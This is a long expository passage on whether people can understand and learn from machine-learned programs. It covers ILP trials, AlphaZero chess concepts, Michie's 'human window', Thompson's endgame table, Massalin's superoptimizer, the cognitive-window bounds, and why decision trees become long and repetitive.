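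A more serious problem is that students could misread the program in some ways and still answer the questions correctly. Suppose a student thought that a pair was exothermic if a chain of any length led from X to Y. If the chemistry questions were direct translations of the family ones, she would have scored 7 out of 7, because none of them was about a pair joined by one reaction or by three. The laboratory's results included such pairs, and they were not exothermic.

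Drawing the questions at random, as the definition requires, would have made this worse. The 17 substances form 272 ordered pairs, and only 16 of them are exothermic. Someone who understood nothing and always answered "false" would be right 94 percent of the time. The student with the any-length misreading would be right 89 percent of the time, so her score would suggest that she understood less. To measure comprehension properly, an experimenter has to pick cases where the correct reading and the likely misreadings give different answers.

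Every rule that the students saw was also correct. Muggleton and colleagues note that people will benefit only if the machine has learned effectively. Suppose Metagol had left out its third rule, which uses q2 twice. The remaining rules would not have explained the pair `(aa,ag)`, because the only route from `aa` to `ag` applies q2 once to reach `ac` and again to reach `ag`. A student would have found the gap by comparing the rules with the ten test results. One who only applied the rules would have missed it and still lost no marks, because no question in the direct translation depends on that rule.

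How accurately people use a program is a good measure of understanding if they will be relying on a program already known to be correct. To test whether people can check a program, an experimenter would have to give some participants one that contains a mistake.

### Teaching people to sort

In the 2022 trial, participants no longer read the learned program at all. Ai and colleagues had a version of Metagol learn how to merge two rows of numbers, each already in order, into one. With plainer names, the program it learned looks like this:

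```
merge(Start,End) :- unpack(Start,Next), step(Next,End).
step(Start,End)  :- compare(Start,Next), step(Next,End).
step(Start,End)  :- compare(Start,Next), add_rest(Next,End).
```

The program unpacks the two rows into two bags. It compares a number from each bag, moves the smaller one to the output and repeats this until one bag is empty. Then it adds whatever is left in the other bag. The experimenters turned these steps into pictures and short sentences, and participants saw only those. So the trial could show whether material derived from a program helps people do a task, but not whether they could read the program.

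Participants used a balance to compare fruits of hidden weight, two at a time. In the merging exercises, they combined two short rows that were already in order. In the sorting exercises, they put six to ten fruits in order from scratch. Half practised merging before sorting, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, some participants saw explanations after every merging exercise, while others saw blank boxes. Nobody got explanations of sorting, and everyone finished with a sorting test.

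Ai and colleagues scored each answer with Spearman's rank correlation. If *dᵢ* is the number of places by which item *i* is out of position in a row of *n*, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The answer 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 puts one item three places too early and three items one place too late. The squares of these errors add up to 12, so the score is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. Negative scores counted as half their absolute value, so a person who sorted the items in exactly the reverse order got 0.5.

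Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people online and analysed data from the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the average, about 20 in each of the four groups. People who had practised merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting.

The theory behind the trial had predicted the effect of order. Once Metagol knows how to merge, it can express sorting in three clauses and has eight predicates to build them from. Without merging it needs five clauses and has six predicates. Multiplying the number of clauses by the logarithm of the number of predicates gives a rough measure of how many programs a learner has to search through:

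3 × ln 8 ≈ 6.2 and 5 × ln 6 ≈ 9.0

If people search in a similar way, sorting should be easier for those who already know how to merge. The result fits this prediction, but forgetting could explain it more simply. People who practised merging first apparently took the sorting test right after practising sorting, while the others did merging exercises in between and had more time to forget. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that position in a sequence affects memory and that a study of teaching order can hardly eliminate this effect.

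They also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with 24 versions of standard sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first and had explanations, the number who used something like quicksort at least once rose from 7 of 20 in practice to 13 in the test. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into lighter and heavier piles, and sorts each pile the same way. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort, which builds up the order by repeated merging, rose from 2 of 20 to 9. Ai and colleagues credit the explanations with helping people adopt an efficient method and carry it out well, though it is odd that explanations of merging led people to quicksort rather than merge sort. The analysis covered several methods in each group and reported the most striking changes, some of which may be due to chance.

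### Explanations written by language models

In these earlier trials, human experts wrote the templates that turned learned programs into explanations, and they had to write new ones for every subject. For their 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues used language models instead. An ILP system first learned a strategy for finding the faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Two language models trained on code then described the learned program in English, another model combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models graded the results. Human experts chose the final explanations from the quarter with the highest grades. For one of the three lessons, they had to reject highly graded explanations that ignored the circuit's structure.

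The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the suspects as evenly as possible. The experimenters scored each choice by the information it would yield, using the same measure of uncertainty that ID3 uses to pick attributes. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, two and six yields 0.81, and one and seven yields 0.54. The best available test always earned the full score of 1, even if it yielded less than 1 bit.

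Ai and colleagues had 144 participants after excluding six who took very long over the questions. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by human experts. All of them then answered fifteen questions, of which five were about circuits and the rest tested whether they could apply the strategy to finding a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

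A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit, but it would reliably detect a difference of a little over half a standard deviation between people who read the language models' explanations and people who read none. In the chemistry experiment, students who saw the rules at once were about 1.15 standard deviations ahead of those who had only the data. If the explanations had helped that much, the trial would almost certainly have shown it.

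Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this subgroup, people who read the experts' short explanations did better on circuits than those who had practised alone (p = 0.046) or read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations still gave no advantage over practising alone. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a single question is a crude way to identify strong learners, so the result is better treated as a lead for another trial than as a finding.

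By contrast, the language models that acted as judges rated the machine-written explanations above the templates that people had written for earlier trials, which they criticised for lacking context and depth. They had instructions to reward depth, creativity and level of detail, but none to penalise an explanation for being more work than the problem itself. All the models in the trial date from 2024 or early 2025, so later ones might write better explanations. But the result is a good reason to test explanations on people, even when a language model rates them highly.

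The chemistry students gained a great deal and may have had the rules in front of them as they answered. In both trials by Ai and colleagues, people studied the explanations during training and took the test afterwards, and the explanations made no significant difference overall. People may find it much easier to follow a learned rule than to absorb it, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Most adults can already put things in order by weight, so the explanations of merging had less to add, whereas almost none of the students could find the chemistry rule.

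### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its knowledge is in a neural network, so it has no written rules for people to read. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) still tried to teach some of this knowledge to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

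They looked for concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line that it had considered. Let *z⁺* and *z⁻* be the network's internal activity, as lists of numbers, at the same point in the two lines. A concept is a list of weights *v* that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, with as few non-zero weights as possible. To see whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped another 27.1 percent of the remainder because these did not seem specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

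Each grandmaster received three or four concepts in the form of puzzles. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
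| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for whole-puzzle changes in this pattern, so the improvement is less certain than they report. They also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. As they acknowledge, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves.

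In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move in front of the enemy king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the king's defences enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead. The player who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

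If the gain is real, symbolic form was not necessary for teaching experts something, just as it had not been sufficient with Quinlan's tree. But a higher score does not show that the grandmasters could check what they learned. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who picked up one of AlphaZero's mistakes would also have scored higher. This risk is small in chess because AlphaZero is so strong, but the grandmasters had no statement of the concept to examine for errors, and Schut and colleagues could not supply one. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and concede that it is not obvious what its examples have in common.

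## Programs that demand too much memory or calculation

Michie's general explanation was that programs people cannot follow demand too much memory or calculation, which puts them outside the "human window". Michie and Johnston's main example was a table of chess moves, which looks nothing like Quinlan's unreadable tree.

### Looking up and looking ahead

A computer can often get the same answer by looking it up or by working it out. Michie and Johnston imagine a schoolchild who needs to find square roots. Squaring a number is easier, so she squares every number she might need, writes the results in a table, and then finds square roots by reading the table backwards.

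Chess endings involve the same choice between memory and calculation. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, mentions a 1977 table for the ending of king and pawn against king. It has 98,304 entries, each pairing a position with the best move, so it needs a lot of memory but almost no calculation. A short program containing only the rules of chess could play the ending equally well with almost no memory, but it would need a lot of calculation because it would try every move, every reply and so on until the game ended.

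A player can't get a useful reason for a move from either the look-up table or the search program. The only reason available from the table is that the move is listed there. The search program can print its entire tree, which includes every reason for the move, but the tree may have a million positions or a hundred million. Michie and Johnston compared this with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where alarms, meter readings and print-outs overwhelmed the operators and led them to make more mistakes. They placed the human window between pure look-up and pure search. They also treated a program's place on this scale as separate from how well it performs, so a weak program can be as hard to understand as a strong one.

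### What a person can store and work through

Michie and Johnston gave figures for the brain with a likely error of about 50 percent. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information taken in through one channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information that a person can have stored by the age of 50 | 10¹⁰ bits at most |
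| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach an item in long-term memory | 2 seconds |

A table might list four million positions, each with four pieces on the board and a recommended move. Recording which of the 64 squares a piece is on takes 6 bits, so each position takes 24 bits, or about 30 with the move. A person reading at full speed, about 30 bits per second, could take in one entry per second and would need 46 days and nights to finish the table. Nobody can learn at full speed for that long, although the memory limit alone does not quite rule it out, since the table would fill only about 1 percent of a lifetime's storage. A reader looking for a pattern could also compare only about seven entries at once.

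Larger tables are too big for a person to learn. The table for the ending of two bishops against queen covers a hundred million positions. Reading it without a break would take almost four years, and it would fill more than a third of what a person can memorize in a lifetime. Computer memories of a trillion bits already existed when Michie and Johnston wrote, and reading one would take about a thousand years.

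A person is too slow to search a tree with a million positions. Even if she could judge each position with a single mental discrimination, which is a very generous assumption, the search would take more than fifteen hours and settle only one move. It would also strain her short-term memory. If every position offers six moves, the tree passes a million positions at the eighth level. To search it in her head, she would have to remember which moves she had tried and the best result so far at each of the eight levels, which makes sixteen items.

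Michie and Johnston argued that people cannot get around these limits by memorising a few principles and working out everything else from them, because people calculate about as slowly as they take in information. They thought experts manage by having the right concepts. On their account, people who do very difficult sums in their heads are good at finding a plan that leaves very little arithmetic to do, rather than especially fast at arithmetic.

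### Thompson's table

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. He had worked backwards through all of the roughly four million positions in this ending and stored the best move for each. With correct play, the side with the queen wins from almost every starting position and never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. Chess masters ordinarily expected to win this ending against anyone.

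Thompson gave his program the rook and had it always choose the move that delayed defeat the longest. He then invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to win with the queen. They tried many times and failed, even though every position they faced was a theoretical win.

Chess players learn that the defender should never separate the king from the rook, because the rook needs the king's protection. The table's moves repeatedly separated them whenever a narrow line of play made the defence last longer. Berliner and Day found these moves bizarre and wanted to know the strategy behind them. Thompson could only tell them that the moves were in the table.

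Michie and Johnston do not report how many games Berliner and Day played or how close they came to winning. The two men also had no chance to study the table, and failing to beat a program is different from failing to understand it. The story still shows that a table can contain correct knowledge that experts lack, and that playing against it may not be enough for them to learn that knowledge.

It might have helped a little if Thompson had also stored in the table the number of moves left before defeat. Day could then have looked up what would happen if the king and rook stayed together, and he might have learned that the defence would collapse ten moves sooner. That is a partial reason, but to find out why it would collapse sooner, he would have to look up the positions that followed, then the positions after those, and he would soon be building a search tree.

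### Decisions that people can reject

Michie and Johnston feared that engineers would use tables like this to control factories, aircraft or weapons. They imagined two supervisors watching such a system make a decision as puzzling as separating its king and rook in chess. The supervisors could not tell whether the decision was brilliant or the system had broken down. Michie and Johnston therefore thought designers had a duty to make a system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable".

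They did not define "scrutable" and "refutable", but their example of an air-defence officer suggests a difference. If the computer reports twenty approaching missiles, the officer must be able to ask why. Its conclusion is scrutable if he can get an explanation he can follow. It is refutable if the explanation also gives him something he can check and reject, such as a report from a radar station he can telephone. American forces did receive three false warnings of a Soviet attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. One came from a tape meant for an exercise and another from a faulty chip. People cancelled all three within minutes.

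Michie and Johnston also described an opposing view, called "technomorphic". On this view, machines and brains have different strengths, so the best method for a machine must differ from the best method for a person, and engineers should choose whichever method is most efficient. Weather forecasting should use partial differential equations, for example, even though the best meteorologists cannot solve them in their heads. Michie and Johnston agreed that imitating people wastes a machine's abilities, but replied that society could afford the waste because computers keep getting cheaper relative to people.

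This reply is good if transparency only makes a program slower, but much weaker if it also makes the program less accurate. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives, but it gave no explanations, and doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors. If a version with explanations had made more wrong diagnoses, the transparency would have harmed patients. Michie and Johnston did not say how many extra errors would be acceptable, but they limited their demand to tasks that are too difficult for a machine alone or on which lives or the economy depend.

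van Emden and Vellino doubt that efficiency and human concepts conflict in the first place. They point out two other ways to play Thompson's ending. One program could use rules that recognise a whole class of positions and recommend a move for it. Another could use rules to choose an intermediate goal, such as a position that is easier to win, and search only as far as that goal. Since a search tree grows exponentially with depth, several shallow searches cost far less than one deep search. Both programs need moderate amounts of memory and calculation, and a computer with moderate amounts of each is cheaper than one with an extreme amount of either. So concepts that mean something to a chess player also save money.

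The argument assumes an idealised market for computers, as van Emden and Vellino acknowledge, and even the cheapest real machines can run all of these programs. It also concerns the balance between memory and calculation, but a program can balance the two well and still be too large for a person to understand. Quinlan's tree, for example, was far more compact than a table and faster than a search, but the chess master could not read it.

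### Four instructions

Some programs need very little memory or calculation and are still hard to understand. In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a system that looks for the shortest possible machine-code program for a given task. One task was the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Most programmers would write it as two comparisons: if the number is above zero return 1, if it is below zero return −1, otherwise return 0. This usually took eight instructions on the processor that Massalin used, although a clever programmer could do it in six. Massalin's system found a way to do it in four:

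```
1.  add.l   d0,d0     double d0
2.  subx.l  d1,d1     subtract d1 and the carry from d1
3.  negx.l  d0        replace d0 with 0 - d0 - carry
4.  addx.l  d1,d1     double d1 and add the carry
```

The number starts in a storage location called `d0`, and the answer ends up in `d1`, whose initial contents don't matter. The carry is a single bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows the available 32 bits or a subtraction has to borrow. A negative number has a 1 as its leading bit, so doubling it pushes that 1 into the carry. Here is what happens to −5, 0 and 5:

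| After instruction | Starting with −5 | Starting with 0 | Starting with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| 2 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| 3 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| 4 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Anyone who can add and subtract can follow these steps while keeping only three values in mind, but it is much harder to see why they work for every number. Tracing all 4.3 billion possible inputs at 18 steps a second would take about thirty years, so a reader needs a general argument, and it is easy to get that argument slightly wrong. Massalin explains that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if `d0` was not zero. This is true of the original number in `d0`, but not always of the doubled one. Doubling −2,147,483,648, the most negative 32-bit number, leaves `d0` at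 zero. A reader who applied the explanation to this zero would expect a carry of 0 and a final answer of −2. The program correctly returns −1, because the carry from the second instruction makes the third one borrow.

Massalin's system found this program by exhaustive search rather than by learning from examples. It received an ordinary program for the sign function and tried every combination of the allowed instructions, first one instruction long, then two and so on, at 50,000 programs a second. To reject wrong candidates quickly, it compared their answers with those of the original program on −1000, 0 and 456, then on every number from −1024 to 1024. These tests did not include the troublesome case above. Massalin inspected the surviving programs by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one. The search did not favor programs that a person would find natural, and Massalin called the logic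 of the result "really convoluted".

The program becomes easier to read with practice. Massalin noticed that the first two instructions also appear in the shortest jump-free program for absolute values, where they also extract a number's sign. A programmer who knows this trick can read the pair as one step. So whether a program fits the human window depends on which concepts the reader already has, as well as how much she can remember and calculate. For similar reasons, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a system that makes scientific discoveries should model what each recipient knows and adapt its teaching to that knowledge.

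### The cognitive window

For years the only limits researchers built into their systems were rules of thumb. In the 1990s, for instance, Bain and Muggleton's learning system for chess endings allowed about seven clauses in each concept's definition, because short-term memory holds about seven items. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) replaced such rules with a formal version of Michie's idea, which they called the cognitive window. It sets one bound on learning a program and another on using it.

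The first bound treats a human learner as someone who searches through possible programs, much as an ILP system does. Suppose that there are *m* templates for clauses, each with a conclusion and at most *j* conditions, and *p* predicates to fill the slots. There are then at most m · p¹⁺ʲ ways to write one clause. If everyone in a group of people H can comprehend at most *n* clauses of a program P, the largest space of programs they can search is

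B(P, H) = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Ai and colleagues conjecture that a learned program from a space larger than this does harm, meaning that its explanatory effect, as defined in the previous section, is below zero.

The second bound concerns the effort of carrying out the program in one's head. Every variable costs 1, a constant costs its number of characters, and an expression costs 1 plus the cost of its parts. A noughts and crosses board (tic-tac-toe) with nine squares therefore costs 10. The cost of answering a question *q* with program P is the total for all the expressions that come up along the way:

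Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t)

Finding a legal move on such a board has a cognitive cost of 34, the sum of 12 for the question, 21 for the question with its answer filled in, and 1 for success. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a learned program brings no benefit unless its cognitive cost is lower than that of a solution that relies on as few ready-made concepts as possible.

Two machine-learned programs for noughts and crosses differ in how much a player must look ahead to use them. One learning system could only make a move and recognise a finished win. Its rule for winning in two moves is to find a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor prevent the player from winning next turn, so the player has to imagine every reply. The other system, MIPlain, could also count "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule is to find a move that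 leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, which the player can see on the board without looking ahead.

### An explanation that did harm

Ai and colleagues first tested explanations of MIPlain's program on noughts and crosses, with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the children. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. The winner is the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

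The main analysis covered 58 people with middling scores on a first test, out of 90 recruited online. Ai and colleagues divided them at random into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine examples and saw the correct answers. One group also saw text and pictures, based on MIPlain's program, that explained why a move was right or wrong. Everyone took a test of fifteen positions before and after the training, with five winnable in one move, five in two and five in three.

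| Positions | Clauses in the learned program | Cheaper than the simplest solution? | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | No | None detected |
| Win in two | 2 | Yes | Better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | Yes | Worse scores (p = 0.005) |

The rule for winning in three moves is to make exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and still be able to win in two moves afterwards. The two groups had started level on these positions, but the group with explanations got worse, and Ai and colleagues concluded that it would have done better learning alone. With a strict correction for testing three kinds of position, the p-value is 0.015 for this harm and 0.084 for the benefit on two-move positions, so only the harm remains significant. A further trial with students had only nine people in its analysis, seven of them with explanations, which is too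 few to confirm either result.

Ai and colleagues believe that people learned only part of the long rule. Someone who remembers "make exactly one pair" and forgets the rest could easily choose a bad move. The researchers asked 30 of the online participants to describe their strategies. None of the 58 descriptions for three-move positions was both complete and unambiguous. For two-move positions, 2 of 37 descriptions from people given explanations met this standard, as did 1 of 33 from people not given them. These figures are lower because the researchers deliberately asked about wrong and hesitant moves. Still, explanations apparently improved people's play without enabling many of them to state the rule.

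The theory that people learned half a rule fits the results, but so do other accounts. The explanations for three-move positions were also longer, and may have tired people or distracted them from the examples. Ai and colleagues did not include a group that read equally long text of another kind, so they could not distinguish between these accounts.

### Whether the bounds predict anything new

In the Island Game, MIPlain had four templates (*m*), two predicates (*p*) and at most two conditions per clause (*j*). This gives 32 possible clauses, 1,024 programs of two clauses, about a million of four and 34 billion of seven. Because the same *m*, *p* and *j* appear on both sides of the comparison, the result depends only on whether the program has more than *n* clauses. Ai and colleagues set *n* at two for the people recruited online and four for the students, taking both values from the strategy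 descriptions in the same experiment. The bound therefore summarises what happened, and testing it would require an independent estimate of *n* made before anyone sees the explanations. The figure of seven for short-term memory is not a safe substitute, because the harmful program had exactly seven clauses and so would not exceed that limit.

One prediction based on the second bound has proved correct. Before the 2022 trial with fruits, Ai and colleagues predicted that explanations of merging would bring no benefit, because the learned program used only the concepts that any solution needs and so could not take less work to run than the simplest solution. They found no benefit, but this is weak support because a trial with about 20 people per group would often miss a modest one.

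The invented chemistry is a harder case for the theory. It fits the first bound, since Metagol's program had four clauses and the students' limit in the Island Game was also four, but it appears to contradict the second. Metagol's rules used only the two reactions on the laboratory's list, and no correct solution could have used fewer. By the reasoning Ai and colleagues applied to merging, the rules took no less mental work than the simplest solution and should not have helped. Yet students who saw them scored more than twice as high as students who had only the data. Hardly any of the chemistry students had a workable method of their own, and the second bound seems to apply only to people who already have one, whom an explanation can help only by offering a method that takes less work.

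The cost measure is also somewhat arbitrary. In the 2022 version, the total covers only a fixed number of steps. The worked example, which merges the numbers 1 and 0, stops after four steps with a total of 60, before the program has compared the two numbers. A different cut-off or way of writing the lists would give a different total for the same mental task.

Both bounds apply to the learned program, but people usually read an explanation of it. In the 2025 trial with circuits, the experts' short explanations and the language models' long ones described the same learned strategy, so the bounds cannot explain why only the short ones seemed to help people who started well. Ai and colleagues suggested that the long ones were more complicated than the task. This may be right, but they suggested it after seeing the results and did not calculate it from either bound.

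## How a poor vocabulary makes rules long and repetitive

MIPlain's rule for winning the Island Game in two moves could be short because its vocabulary included the concept of a pair. A learner that lacks a useful concept can often still produce correct answers, but its rules need many small tests in place of one test on the right attribute.

### Points on a line

Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, showed this with Expert-Ease, a commercial package that extended ID3 to numbers. He gave it ten points and told it whether each one lay on the line Y = X:

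```
yes:  (1,1)  (3,3)  (6,6)  (10,10)
no:   (1,0)  (0,1)  (2,1)  (5,1)  (6,7)  (8,9)
```

Most people see the rule at once. Expert-Ease could compare X with a number and Y with a number, but it could not compare X with Y, so it carved the plane into rectangles of "yes" and "no". If ID3's gain formula chooses the tests, one possible result is this tree (with neighbouring tests merged to save space):

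```
Y is 10 or more:            yes
Y is 7 to 9:                no
Y is 2 to 6:                yes
Y is 0 or 1
    X is 1 and Y is 1:      yes
    otherwise:              no
```

The tree classifies all ten points correctly, but it puts (2,6) on the line and (8,8) off it. It misclassifies 64 of the 121 points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 10, whereas someone who always answered "no" would misclassify only 11.

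As Bloomfield noted, more examples would give smaller rectangles and better predictions. But they would also make the tree longer. A rectangle that covers two points on the line also covers points off it, so each of the 11 points on the line needs its own rectangle. Each of the 20 points directly above or beside them also needs its own. A correct tree for this small grid therefore has at least 31 endpoints. Expert-Ease accepted whole numbers from −32,766 to 32,767, and a correct tree for that range would need 196,600 endpoints to express "X equals Y".

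In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied that Bloomfield had only repeated the familiar fact that a rule, whether hand-written or learned, can express no more than its language allows. (Michie declared that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.) Bratko and Michie were right that the vocabulary was at fault. A programmer who could only compare X and Y with fixed numbers would have to write the same rectangles. A learner given the attribute "X equals Y" would need only one test.

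A person writing one rectangle after another would soon notice that she was missing a word and add it, whereas ID3 keeps adding tests. Bratko and Michie said that learning tools help experts see where attributes are missing. This is true when two cases have the same value on every attribute but belong to different classes, because no tree can separate them. Bloomfield's points never conflict in this way, since X and Y together always determine the class. His vocabulary was enough to classify every point correctly, but not to express the rule concisely. The same may have been true of Quinlan's 49 chess attributes. They were enough to build a tree without mistakes, so only the tree's length suggested that better attributes might exist.

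A vocabulary can also include misleading attributes. Bloomfield repeated an example in which every patient in the training set has a different age, so age separates the examples perfectly even if it has nothing to do with the disease. Bratko and Michie answered that newer systems reliably discarded such attributes as long as the training set was not too small. A large training set helps with age because many patients will be the same age, but it would not help with a patient number under ID3's original formula. Each number belongs to only one patient, so a test on it always produces groups of one and has the largest possible gain.

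### A fifteenth morning

Bloomfield also observed that one extra example could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different rule, perhaps with tests on attributes that the old rule had ignored. Quinlan's weather data can show how this happens. Suppose that an overcast morning turns up that is also hot, humid and windy, a kind missing from his fourteen, and that it is unsuitable, although the old tree classes it as suitable. With this morning in the training set, the gain from testing outlook first drops from 0.246 bits to 0.083, while the gain from humidity is 0.186. Humidity moves to the top, and ID3 builds a new tree. Two of its later choices are ties, and one way of settling them gives:

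```
humidity = high
    outlook = sunny:              N
    outlook = overcast
        windy = false:            P
        windy = true
            temperature = hot:    N
            temperature = mild:   P
            temperature = cool:   (no cases)
    outlook = rain
        windy = true:             N
        windy = false:            P
humidity = normal
    outlook = sunny:              P
    outlook = overcast:           P
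    outlook = rain
        windy = true:             N
        windy = false:            P
```

The old tree had three tests, while the new one has seven, including temperature, which the old tree did not use. Yet the two trees disagree about only one of the 36 possible kinds of morning, the one just added. For one other kind, the new tree has no cases on which to base an answer. Someone who had learned the old tree would have to compare the two branch by branch to discover that almost nothing had changed. If she had written the rules herself, she would probably have kept them and added an exception: overcast mornings are suitable unless they are also hot, humid and windy.

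### One chess problem in three forms

Gaines, in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, compared trees and rules with a format that allows exceptions. One of his examples was the 647-case chess problem described earlier. The first three tests in ID3's tree are whether the king, knight and rook stand in line, whether the rook bears on the king, and whether it bears on the knight. If any answer is no, the knight's side is safe. The rest of the tree, with branches that give the same answer merged, is:

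```
king to knight = 3
    king to rook = 2 or 3:                  lost
    king to rook = 1
        rook to enemy king = 1:             lost
        rook to enemy king = 2 or 3:        safe
king to knight = 2
    knight to enemy king = 2 or 3:          safe
    knight to enemy king = 1
        king to rook = 2 or 3:              lost
        king to rook = 1
            rook to enemy king = 1:         lost
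            rook to enemy king = 2 or 3:    safe
king to knight = 1
    knight to enemy king = 2 or 3:          safe
    knight to enemy king = 1
        king to rook = 2 or 3:              lost
        king to rook = 1:                   safe
```

The four lines about the rook under "king to knight = 3" appear again, word for word, under "king to knight = 2", and a shortened version appears under "king to knight = 1".

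The second form is a list of fifteen rules from C4.5, ID3's successor. Three of them have one condition each, such as "if the pieces are not in line, safe". Six have two conditions. The remaining six cover the lost positions and have five conditions each. This is one of them:

```
IF    king, knight and rook are in line
AND   the rook bears on the king
AND   the rook bears on the knight
AND   king to knight is 3
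AND   king to rook is 2
THEN  lost
```

All six begin with the same three conditions, so 18 of their 30 conditions say the same three things over and over.

The third form is the five-line rule given earlier, which starts from the default that the knight's side is safe. This is true of 613 cases, and a single exception covers the other 34. The exception states the three shared conditions once and ends with these two:

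```
(king to knight is 3        OR  knight to enemy king is 1)
AND
(king to rook is 2 or 3     OR  rook to enemy king is 1)
```

Counting "2 or 3" as two conditions, as Gaines did, the parts add up as follows:

| Form | Conditions | Conclusions | Gaines's complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 30 | 20 | 33.2 |
| List of rules | 45 | 15 | 31.0 |
| Default with exceptions | 8 | 2 | 6.6 |

The complexity score combines the number of conditions and conclusions with the number of boxes and surplus connecting lines in a diagram of the program. For the list of rules, Gaines based the score on 70 conditions and conclusions, but the rules he printed have only 60. With 60, the score would be 27, and the drop to 6.6 would still be large.

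The three forms, which Gaines calls logically equivalent, agree on all 647 cases in the data but disagree on one that is missing. Four attributes with three values each and three with two allow 648 combinations. The tree classifies the missing one as "safe", and the other two forms classify it as "lost". In that position the knight's king stands between the rook and the knight, and the enemy king is next to both pieces. The disagreement is harmless if the distances count king moves, because the two kings would then be side by side, which chess forbids. In a problem with less complete data, three programs that agreed on every known case could easily disagree about cases that do occur.

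### Why trees repeat themselves

The repetition comes from the word "or". The exception's last two lines have the form (A or B) and (C or D). A tree can test only one condition at a time, and its branches never rejoin. It needs one copy of the tests for C and D on the branch where A is true, and another on the branch where A is false and B is true. A list of if-then rules also repeats conditions, because each rule can join them only with "and". It needs separate rules for A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. In the chess problem, C covers two values, "2" and "3", so there are six rules instead of four.

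The cost grows quickly. Take a concept with *k* brackets joined by "and", each of which offers a choice of two conditions:

(A₁ or B₁) and (A₂ or B₂) and … and (Aₖ or Bₖ)

Suppose a formula has *k* brackets joined by "and", each containing two different conditions joined by "or". The formula has 2*k* conditions. There are 2ᵏ ways to satisfy it with just one true condition in each bracket, and a decision tree needs a separate "yes" endpoint for each way. A list of rules needs 2ᵏ rules of *k* conditions each. With ten brackets, the formula has 20 conditions, the tree has at least 1,024 "yes" endpoints, and the rules have 10,240 conditions in total.

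Gaines avoided the copies by letting branches rejoin, so that A and B both lead to one shared question about C and D. All three of his forms use the same attributes, but his format could combine them with an "or" and then continue to further questions, which ID3's trees could not do. A richer way of combining attributes would not have helped with Bloomfield's line, because the vocabulary there was missing an attribute.

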